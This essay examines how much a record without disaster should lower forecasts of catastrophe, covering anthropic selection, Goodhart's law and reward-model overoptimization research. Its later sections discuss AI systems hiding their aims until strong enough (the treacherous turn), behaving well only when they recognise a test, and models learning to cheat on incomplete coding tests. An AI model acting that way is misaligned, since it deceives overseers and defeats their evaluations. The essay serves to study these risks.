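A forecaster who never states a probability never has to lose any trust. Alexander only partly answers this problem. A listener can use his advice about Penny to judge how fast to lose trust in someone who gives a probability, but not in someone who says only that the next shipment "could start World War III".

In the Ukraine example, the 2% is Alexander's own estimate. He writes that a warning about HIMARS "seems" closer to a 2% chance than to a definite prediction. If he had read the same warnings as 20%, three quiet steps would have lowered the theory's probability from 50% to 34%, and the commentators he criticizes would have had a fair point. Like the engineer, anyone who gave a vague warning can also choose the number afterwards.

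The obvious remedy is to ask forecasters for their probability before the step. It also helps to score them on many separate dangers, because one series without a catastrophe can hardly test a 2% forecast. Someone who gives 2% to each of 200 unrelated warnings should expect about four to come true. If none did, listeners would have good reason to think the 2% was too high, because there would be only about a 2% chance of that if the forecasts were right.

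Several readers pointed out that much of the warning about escalation in Ukraine came from Putin himself, who decides whether to escalate and benefits if other governments believe he will. A doctor, by contrast, gains nothing by exaggerating the danger of a drug. People can reasonably discount threats that Putin has repeatedly failed to carry out, and many of the commentators were saying little more than that. But a bluff about tanks doesn't show that nothing would make him escalate, so, as with Castro and the pundit, a listener who stops believing the threats should go back to an independent estimate of what would.

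### The waterfall at the end of the river

People can be right to lose confidence in a forecast before the event, even if the forecast turns out to be correct. Suppose a woman in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall somewhere in the next ten miles, and thinks it is equally likely to be in any of them. After five miles without one she should be 67% sure, and after nine miles only 29% sure. If the waterfall is in the tenth mile, these revisions took her further from the truth, even though they were correct given what she had seen.

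As with the letter in the desk, the next mile has meanwhile become more dangerous, so she would be wrong to relax. If the dam collapses in its thirtieth year, neighbours who trusted the engineer a little less in the twenty-ninth will have reasoned well, provided they did not treat their doubt as proof that the valley was safe.

A missing signal can also make someone more worried. Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, gives an example from Katja Grace, another writer on the subject. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill. The risk of death is 8% at the start. If the boat passes the one-mile point without a sign, the waterfall is certain and the risk rises to 10%.

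The traveller is 80% confident that the risk will rise to 10%, but has no reason to adopt that figure in advance, because there is a 20% chance that the sign will appear and the risk will drop to zero. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 8%. Carlsmith thinks that some sensible views about AI are like this. Someone might think that advanced AI will probably arrive and that its arrival would carry a small risk of catastrophe. As the years go by without any sign that progress has stopped, that person should become somewhat more worried, and should relax again only if advanced AI arrives and causes no catastrophe.

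But the rise has a limit. A traveller who jumps from 8% to 50% because the sign is missing can't use the river to justify it. More generally, Carlsmith points out that people should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow by a factor of x. Someone who now gives a disaster a 1% chance should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever give it 10%.

Carlsmith found a problem with one of his own cautious estimates through a similar check. He had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he saw such systems built, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that, and decided that 5% had been too low. The fact that a modest probability falls little when nothing happens is no reason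 to think it was right.

He also criticizes people who let evidence move them in only one direction. In 2018 he overheard someone who worried about AI say, "I will accept empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort." That goes well beyond the doctor's defence, under which every quiet step still counts slightly. The loss after three quiet steps is only 1.5 percentage points, but a forecaster who keeps ignoring such small losses will have ignored 15 points after thirty steps.

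## The view that a quiet record says nothing either way

Ignoring those small losses would be reasonable if quiet years were no evidence at all. Some people argue that they aren't evidence because the forecast and its rivals predict the same past, so the past can't help anyone choose between them. Others argue that nobody could ever observe their own extinction, so the fact that nobody has done so is no evidence either way.

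### Grue emeralds

The "blite" ravens are a variant of an example from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before some future date t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are green".

Whether "grue" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it depends on which words a person starts with. The word "bleen" means blue if observed before t, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise", and would think "green" was the contrived word.

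Hardly anyone expects blue emeralds. As with the ravens, that confidence has to come from earlier beliefs, such as the belief that a stone's colour doesn't depend on the date.

### Evidential screening

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a similar claim about AI, using a dispute over AGI as its example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which AGI is an asteroid heading for Earth and a cult reasons as Bostrom does. Models based on either view can fit the history of AI so far, which contains no catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. According to the paper, the ratio should stay there as more quiet years go by. The paper's term for this is "evidential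 screening".

If the data can't separate two models, which one is more probable depends on their starting probabilities. The essay describes ideal reasoners who give a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer its description is, halving it for each extra bit. But the length depends on the language, as does the oddness of "grue". A catastrophe may take fewer words to describe in a language built around AI systems that pursue the wrong goals than in one built around medical risks and benefits.

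Differences in language can leave two reasoners with very different estimates, as an invented example shows. Suppose one reasoner's language favours a group of dangerous models over a group of safe ones by ten bits, and another's favours the safe models by ten bits. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% under the dangerous models and 5% under the safe ones, the first reasoner will estimate it at 89.9% and the second at 5.1%. One bit of evidence against the dangerous models would lower the first estimate only to 89.8%.

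The essay accepts that the disagreement is limited by the length of the program needed to translate one language into the other. It calls that program massive but doesn't estimate its length for any real pair of views. According to the essay, neither man runs such models, and Bostrom's paper works through risks from 1% to 99% instead of defending one number.

Asteroids are the essay's example of a risk that people can estimate well. No scientist has watched an asteroid big enough to end humanity hit Earth, but astronomers can track asteroids and calculate their orbits. Each routine observation changes the estimated chance of a collision, so two astronomers who began with very different opinions would soon have to agree. Engineers who can drill into a dam and test the concrete are in a similar position. So people can sometimes find evidence about a disaster without precedent, but another year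 without the disaster may not be such evidence.

### How many bits a quiet record provides

How close the likelihood ratio is to 1 depends on the dates in the forecast. A quiet record multiplies the forecast's odds relative to the rival "it will never happen" by 1 − F, where F is the probability the forecast gave to the event happening by now. This amounts to −log₂(1 − F) bits of evidence against the forecast.

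| Elapsed share F | Bits against the forecast | What a probability of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 49% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 44% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 9% |
| 99% | 6.6 | 1% |

A quiet record is nearly uninformative only in the top row, where the forecast gave catastrophe little chance of happening by now. The essay claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh people's starting opinions. This is true of a forecast of one in a million a year, which would lose only about 0.001 bits of support in that time, but an estimate that low is hardly a warning. A forecast of 1% a year would lose 14.5 bits, more than enough to cancel the ten-bit head start in the example above.

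A forecaster can have a good reason for a low F. If the engineer says the dam will fail once the reservoir is full, her forecast loses no support while the reservoir is half empty. "All emeralds are grue" is an extreme case, because its F against "all emeralds are green" is zero until t.

But this protection also keeps the forecast from gaining support. If the engineer gave no probability to the dam failing in the first ten years, the likelihood ratio between her forecast and "never" after ten quiet years is exactly 1. She can't claim those years as a success, even though they went just as she expected, because the people who trust the dam expected the same thing.

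The same quiet record can be highly informative about a different pair of hypotheses. Suppose two engineers both forecast a sudden collapse, but the first gives it a 5% chance of happening within ten years and the second gives it 90%. Ten quiet years had a probability of 95% under the first forecast and 10% under the second, so they shift the odds by a factor of 9.5 (3.2 bits) in favour of the first.

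### Agreeing in advance on what would count

As a remedy, the essay recommends that rival camps look for a precursor, an observable event that both believe must come before the catastrophe. Its example for AI is a system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and its example for a new pandemic is sustained transmission between people. The camps must also agree beforehand on how the event would change their estimates because, the essay argues, the same event can raise one camp's estimate and lower the other's.

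Suppose both camps agree that no catastrophe can happen without the AI precursor. The worried camp's model gives the precursor a 60% chance of happening in the next five years, and the other camp's model gives it 10%. If it happens, the odds favoring the worried model over the other rise sixfold, or by 2.6 bits. If five years pass without it, those odds fall by 1.2 bits. Either way, the camps learn something before any catastrophe, but only because their models give the precursor different probabilities. If both models had given it a 30% chance, its arrival would not have changed the odds, even though both camps consider it necessary for a catastrophe.

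The remedy weakens the argument that came before it. If two models differ about how often any visible event should happen, the record already contains some evidence about them, because it includes everything AI systems have done as well as the absence of a catastrophe. The essay makes a good case that this absence may be uninformative by itself. But it also makes the much stronger claim that all the available data fit both models equally well, which it assumes without checking any actual record.

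The essay is more convincing about definitions. People can easily check whether a dam has burst, but a common definition of existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite period of history can prove that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. Any test with a fixed deadline will therefore misjudge some possible futures, and two camps using different tests may be estimating the chances of different events.

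### The anthropic shadow

The other argument that a quiet record is no evidence doesn't depend on dates, so it would apply even to a forecast with an F of 90%. If the dam had burst, the townspeople would have drowned, so they could only observe a dam that was still standing. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them.

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* explains selection effects with a fishing net. Catching a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, would suggest that the pond has no small fish, unless the net can't hold small ones. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* applies the idea to people who predict the end of the world. Anyone who notices that such a prediction failed must live in a world that survived, so the essay argues that doomsday preachers might be good forecasters despite their record.

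Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put this into a formula. Let B be a catastrophe in some past period, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, and let E be the fact that people exist today. P is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity would survive it. Then:

P(B|E) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the answer is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth. The volcano stays quiet on 500 of them. It erupts on the other 500, and people survive on only 50 of those. That leaves 550 planets with people. Only 50 of these, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the volcano erupted on half of the original thousand.

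Ćirković and colleagues divide the 50% by the 9% and get an "overconfidence" factor of 5.5. They conclude that people who estimate a danger from their own past will underestimate it. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they place no confidence in estimates from the historical record for events that nobody could survive.

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares where scientists rely on traces left on Earth. Searching the sky for asteroids largely avoids it, because astronomers can count objects that have not yet hit anything. As a possible sign of the bias, the researchers plotted known impact craters by size and age and noted that very large recent ones are missing. Such craters would also be missing if large impacts were rare. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark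 dusk of disaster*, a discussion of the paper, a reader who replotted the data found even less sign of the bias than in the original graph.

Some writers who accept the bias think it makes the present more dangerous. According to *A Pin and a Balloon*, a paper on global warming, accounting for the bias shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which still leaves millions of years. But the planet may also be overdue for a catastrophe, like an over-inflated balloon, so unexpectedly small human actions could set it off.

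### Survival is also evidence

The formula correctly describes what survivors should expect to find in the historical record if they already know P. But survivors who consult the record know what they found and want to estimate P. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that their survival is overlooked evidence that P is low, because they would probably have died if P were high. This evidence exactly cancels the bias in the record.

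Suppose the chance of an eruption in a given period is either 50% or 10%, and geologists find that none occurred. An observer on another planet would give this finding a probability of 50% on the high value and 90% on the low one, and so would multiply the odds of the low value by 1.8. The survivors can reach their answer in two steps. First, if a tenth of eruptions leave survivors, the probability that people still exist is 55% on the high value and 91% on the low one. Second, given that people exist, the probability of finding no eruption is 91% on the high value and 99% on the low one.

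| Likelihood ratio in favour of the low value | If Q is 10% | If nobody survives an eruption |
|---|---|---|
| People still exist | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| No eruption, given that people exist | 1.09 | 1 |
| Both together | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Survivors who look only at the middle row will think their clean record is almost worthless as evidence. Thomas compares this to neglecting a base rate. If an eruption would kill everyone, the clean record adds nothing once people know they are alive, but being alive already gives them all the evidence the distant observer has.

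Thomas makes the same point with two characters. Jack lives on Earth, and Jill lives on Mars, where nobody is at risk of extinction. Both study Earth's geological record. Unlike Jack, Jill could have seen humanity die out, but they know the same things about the eruptions, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a catastrophe that kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People under a blue sky will have had fewer catastrophes than average, just as survivors have. Yet they have no reason to adjust their estimate of the catastrophe rate for this, because once they have counted the catastrophes in their past, the colour of the sky provides no further information about the rate. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, similarly argues that the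 logic of selection applies to any set of things, not just observers.

The fishing net analogy is misleading because it leaves out how the fisherman got the net. Thomas points out that if somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. He also imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence for the diet, because she chose them for having lived so long. If she had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for it.

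Selection can bias an estimate of how often dams fail. An inspector who visits only the towns still standing below dams will miss the towns that a flood has destroyed. Residents who count their own town's quiet years are not making that mistake.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* also tests this view with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. She survives the first round and must play again, with either gun. If survival were no evidence, she would have no reason to prefer one gun to the other. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. One commenter defended the opposite view but later withdrew the defence.

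### What the objections settle

The remaining disagreement is about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Philosophers have two main theories. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person should reason as though she were a random observer in her world. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat a world with more observers as more probable to begin with. The two theories give different answers to several famous puzzles, but *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, found that they give the same answer here.

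Its example is the Cold War. Suppose the underlying risk of extinction was equally likely to be 99% or 10%. The chance of survival was then either 1% or 90%, so under both theories, survivors should put the odds at 90 to 1 that the risk had been low. The theories agree because all the worlds still possible have the same population.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* found that the shadow returns if there are many inhabited planets and a person treats herself as a random choice from only those observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. But it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean on a planet with a different history, and other choices of group do not give the same result. Thomas admits that his conclusion depends on the disputed principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. So the objections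 are not a proof that every theory must accept. They do show that anyone who thinks survival is no evidence needs more than "we could not have observed anything else" to support that view. They need a theory that explains why survival is no evidence, and an answer to the problem of the two guns.

If the objections are right, a quiet record has its ordinary weight, whether large or small, even when the disaster would have killed everyone. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) of the natural risk of human extinction. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years favours an annual risk of one in 100 million over one of about one in 14,000 by a factor of a million, or 20 bits. Nearly all of those years provide no evidence against a forecast of extinction by AI, because nobody expected AI to kill people before it existed.

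### Using the date at which Earth formed

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, set an upper limit on how often natural events sterilize planets without counting Earth's survival as evidence. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but they did not think this could rule out the possibility that something sterilizes the average region every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky.

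For most such disasters, they could look at other objects whose destruction would not have harmed Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole, for example, and astronomers can see many stars that are more than ten billion years old. The difficult case was vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of empty space to a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it arrived.

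Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that such events strike any given region at a constant rate, on average once every τ years. The chance that a region is still intact after a time t is then e^(−t/τ). Suppose a planet forms at a time t_p after the Big Bang and observers appear on it after a further time t_o. The region has to survive for the whole of that period, which has a probability of:

e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ)

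The factor with t_o is the same for planets that formed early and late, so it cancels when they are compared. The comparison therefore doesn't require knowing how long observers usually take to evolve, which nobody knows. Multiplying the rate at which habitable planets formed at each date by e^(−t_p/τ) predicts when an observer's planet is likely to have formed.

If catastrophes were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. If τ, the average time between sterilizing events, is one billion years, a region is about 150 times as likely to be intact 4.1 billion years after the Big Bang as 9.1 billion years after it. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would then be surprisingly late. Using an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom calculated the chance that an observer's planet would have formed at least that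 late. The chance is below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if it is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if it is less than 1.1 billion. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that sterilizing events happen no more than about once in a billion years.

The calculation assumes that observers exist, so the selection effect can't bias it. Its evidence is the date, and observers elsewhere could have found an earlier one.

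The physicist Adrian Kent soon objected that this works only for a catastrophe that can also strike before a planet forms (*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, 2005). If planets face a danger only after they form, as with asteroids, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting until observers appear, so Earth's formation date is no evidence about that danger. Vacuum decay, by contrast, would also stop new planets from forming. In their revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the formation date only for vacuum decay.

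They also applied their limit to particle accelerators, which some people feared might set off vacuum decay. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. A safety report for the Brookhaven laboratory suggested that these natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion a year. Kent replied that under sufficiently cautious assumptions the report supported a factor of only ten. He added that even a one-in-a-trillion risk was not obviously acceptable when the disaster would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations.

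Thomas thinks Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to use Earth's formation date. If survival counts as evidence, the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang without vacuum decay in this region imply that τ, the mean time to decay, is above 4.5 billion years at the 95% level. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is 2.5 billion years, which is weaker, but people who reject Thomas's argument can also accept it. Neither limit applies to nuclear war or engineered diseases, which became possible so recently that the age of Earth is no evidence about them.

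## The view that safe behaviour so far was never a test

If the dam's ten years without failure were all dry, they hardly count against a forecast that it will fail in a flood. People who fear advanced AI make the same argument about the good behaviour of AI systems so far. They accept that the record is genuine but say it comes from mild conditions, while the forecast is about extreme ones.

If they are right, the elapsed share F depends on which conditions have occurred, not on how many years have passed. Suppose the engineer is sure the dam will give way at some water level between 20 and 40 metres, and thinks every level in that range equally likely. If the water has never risen above 21 metres, F is 5%, whether the record covers ten years or a thousand. If the water reached 38 metres last spring and the dam held, F is 90%, and the odds of her forecast against "never" have dropped to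 a tenth of what they were.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A clean record is a proxy for safety, so this argument relies on Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which Garrabrant first listed in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. A proxy usually equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a large error. Height helps in basketball, but the best player may be only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse. If the error varies as much as the goal, and both follow a bell curve, two extra points of proxy score bring one extra point of the goal on average. The goal then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. That changes if very large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law,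 with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that how often such errors occur determines whether pushing the proxy too far is useless or harmful.

Causal failures happen when somebody changes the proxy without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades does not teach students anything by doing so, and a dam manager who blocks the drain where inspectors measure seepage does not strengthen the wall.

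Adversarial failures involve another agent with its own aims. For example, would-be professional basketball players lie about their height. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them to collect it. Garrabrant also counts the "treacherous turn" as an adversarial failure, in which an AI with its own aims does what people want while it is too weak to take over, and stops once it is strong enough. Developers who select for good behaviour in training would keep such an AI as readily as an honest one.

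In the extremal kind, the proxy tracks the goal within the normal range but not outside it. People evolved a taste for sugar when food contained little of it, and that taste led them to nourishing food. When sugar is unlimited, the same taste makes them ill. Height is also a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play. Data on people of ordinary height would not have shown this.

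Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal failures arise. In "model insufficiency", people have learned an approximation that holds only where they had data, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read correctly up to its design limit and too low above it. In their simplest formula, the goal equals the proxy plus x up to a boundary, and the proxy plus y above it. If the boundary is 30, x is 0 and y is −50, every reading up to 30 matches the goal, and just past 30 the goal drops to −20.

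*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, says that extremal failures bring sharp changes "often with little or no warning". This is true when the failure comes from crossing a boundary, but a poor approximation usually gets worse gradually, so careful people have some chance of noticing.

The claim that friendly AI behaviour was never a test combines several of these mechanisms. Companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer may show only that the training changed the answers (the causal mechanism). The extremal mechanism applies if a weak AI's aims match people's in everyday situations but not in unfamiliar ones, and the adversarial mechanism applies if the AI is hiding its aims until it is more powerful. Testing AI systems in a wider range of situations could expose extremal failures, but it may not expose an AI that recognises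 a test and behaves well during it.

### A turn that shows in advance

Researchers have measured extremal failure in language models. To train a chatbot, companies often ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network (a reward model) to predict their choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when developers optimise too strongly for it.

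Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on at most 90% of these labels. Finally, they trained GPT-3 language models to score highly on the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

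The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured how far each method had moved the answers from those of the original model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and wrote d for its square root. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

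The gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas for the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The best-of-n formula, chosen after seeing results for n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to 60,000, where the distance d is about 3.2. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, were more robust to optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs were hardly better than guessing. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

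Invented values show what such a turn looks like beforehand. With a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula, the true reward is:

| Distance d | True reward R | Change from one unit earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.9 |

The reward peaks at d = a/2b = 5 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 10. But each unit increase in d adds 0.2 less than the one before, so the flattening is visible from the start. Someone who knew the formula and had measured the reward only at d = 1 and d = 2 could solve for a and b and predict the peak at d = 5.

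Small errors in the measured reward can move the estimated peak a long way. If the reward at d = 2 were measured as 1.7 instead of 1.6, the estimate would be 9.5, and if it were measured as 1.5, the estimate would be 3.5. Choosing the wrong formula can cause a much larger error. The logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning also fits 0.9 and 1.6 exactly, with a = 0.9 and b ≈ 0.144, but its peak is at about 188. At d = 3 the two formulas differ by only 0.12. The same problem arises with real data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of training methods that do without a separate reward model, found that the logarithmic formula and a quadratic in d fitted its results about equally well. The flattening is a reason to watch for a peak, but it is poor evidence of where the peak lies.

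An abrupt break may give even less warning. Suppose the true reward rises by 0.9 with every step and then drops to −20 at d = 4. The measurements at 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7, the same as they would be if the reward rose for ever, so the likelihood ratio between "it will break at 4" and "it will never break" is 1. A measurement of 2.7 at d = 3 would nearly refute a forecast of a smooth peak at 5, but it would not count against the forecast of a break.

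Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the proxy's training range. They didn't expect adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it, and they warn that their formulas, which are based on results from these models, may stop working once models are strong enough.

### Breaks without warning

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found abrupt changes in behaviour in much simpler systems. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulations (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game). They trained agents on each one, made the networks up to 100 or 10,000 times larger, depending on the task, and measured the agents' performance on the true reward.

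In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true goal is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp and keep them there. Average speed rose, because most cars were already on the highway and no longer had to make room, but the average journey took much longer.

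Larger networks lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. Behaviour changed abruptly in four of these cases. In the fifth, the true reward fell without an abrupt change, as larger networks reduced a diabetic patient's risk but made the treatment more expensive. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, but the agents still exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends will not catch every failure.

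They also tried to detect bad agents automatically, by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they report did little better than guessing on at least one of five tasks, though one did well on the pandemic task. Even a perfect detector of this kind would only detect a bad agent that already existed, which is useful in a simulation but may be too late in the real world.

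The experiment shows that an abrupt break can occur without an adversary, and that good results from smaller agents may not indicate that one is coming. It does not give a base rate for such breaks, because Pan and colleagues wrote the reward functions to be flawed. Their networks were also tiny. In the merging task, the checked agent had a single hidden layer of four units. A change that looks abrupt between two sizes might look gradual if somebody trained the sizes in between.

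### What researchers can now predict

Work from 2026 on language models finds that people can predict some turning points if they measure the right quantity or have seen similar turns before. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. In their formula, performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes log M, more optimisation brings no gain and risks doing harm.

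The formula closely fitted the experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for human judges. It lets developers estimate a safe limit before they reach it, but it implies that the limit rises slowly as data is added. If we ignore a factor for how far comparisons carry over between questions, increasing the number of comparisons from 300 to 300,000 slightly more than doubles the limit and raises the attainable gain by about half.

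A record of safe behaviour can also hide changes that other measurements reveal. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on problems with incomplete tests that a program could pass without solving the problem. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around the hundredth training step and then fell to 12%. At intervals, the researchers asked the model whether given solutions were correct, whether the flawed tests would accept them, and what the tests failed to check. Its answers improved before cheating became common, and the scores for these answers predicted later cheating while cheating was still rare.

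Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) go further in *SimHack* and predict when cheating will take over. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts cheat. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then used it to predict the onset for a larger model under eight training plans it had not seen. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of each plan. How often a model cheated before training was a poor guide to the onset, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it.

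However, the simulator needs earlier runs on the same set of problems, and no such runs exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Warning times also differ between failures. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers six kinds of cheating and finds that tricks of tone and wording tend to appear early in training and self-praise later. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training collapse in which the model began to take erratic numbers of turns about fifteen steps before its reward fell. None of this work tests a failure that would end in human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines which models could be informative about such a failure and notes that none of the earlier studies of Goodhart's law it reviews directly addressed that question.

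### The gap between "before" and "after"

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument to an AI that could kill everyone. They divide AI development into "before" and "after", in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, so engineers can study its failures and try again. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Engineers can test their methods only before, but the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try". On this account, AI's whole safe record comes from "before", just as the dam's safe record comes from dry years.

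Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect such a sharp division. Most technologies develop in steps, and engineers made cars and planes safer by fixing each version's faults. There is also a wide range between a powerless agent and one that can take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch it off but it can't wipe out humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through this range too, with people noticing and correcting problems as it does. They point out that chatbots have become far more controllable since the first GPT model because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

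The book anticipates part of this with a story about dragons. If people enslaved young dragons, it would hardly matter whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly, because the adults would roast their masters either way. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth would matter.

The argument about the gap does not depend entirely on how fast AI will pass through the middle range, which is a separate dispute. Suppose the reservoir fills by one metre a year. Slow filling helps a great deal if the wall bends a little more with each metre, because engineers can notice the bending and lower the water in time. But it only delays the collapse if a hidden flaw gives way at 35 metres with no bending beforehand.

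Gao and colleagues' formulas suggest when repeated correction works. If developers collect fresh human judgements and retrain the reward model k times over the same total distance d, the final reward should rise by bd log k. This calculation rests on simplifying assumptions, and they did not test it. The gain depends on people being able to judge the answers at every new stage. Developers would not get it by patching only the failures they happen to notice, or at a stage where one failure is fatal.

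A long middle period, with AI systems strong enough to win some contests and lose others, would better test whether AIs are biding their time. Some of these systems would presumably misjudge their chances and act too early. If many capable systems had real opportunities to resist control for years and none did, that would count against the forecast, unless Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted in advance that every one of them would wait.

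### Whether the forecast is unfalsifiable

Barnett and colleagues' charge that the book's theory is unfalsifiable rests partly on what people have not seen. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that training never covered. People rarely, if ever, catch these systems plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". (They wrote this in November 2025, before the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, which Deng and colleagues cite as a sign that developers can't close every loophole in advance.)

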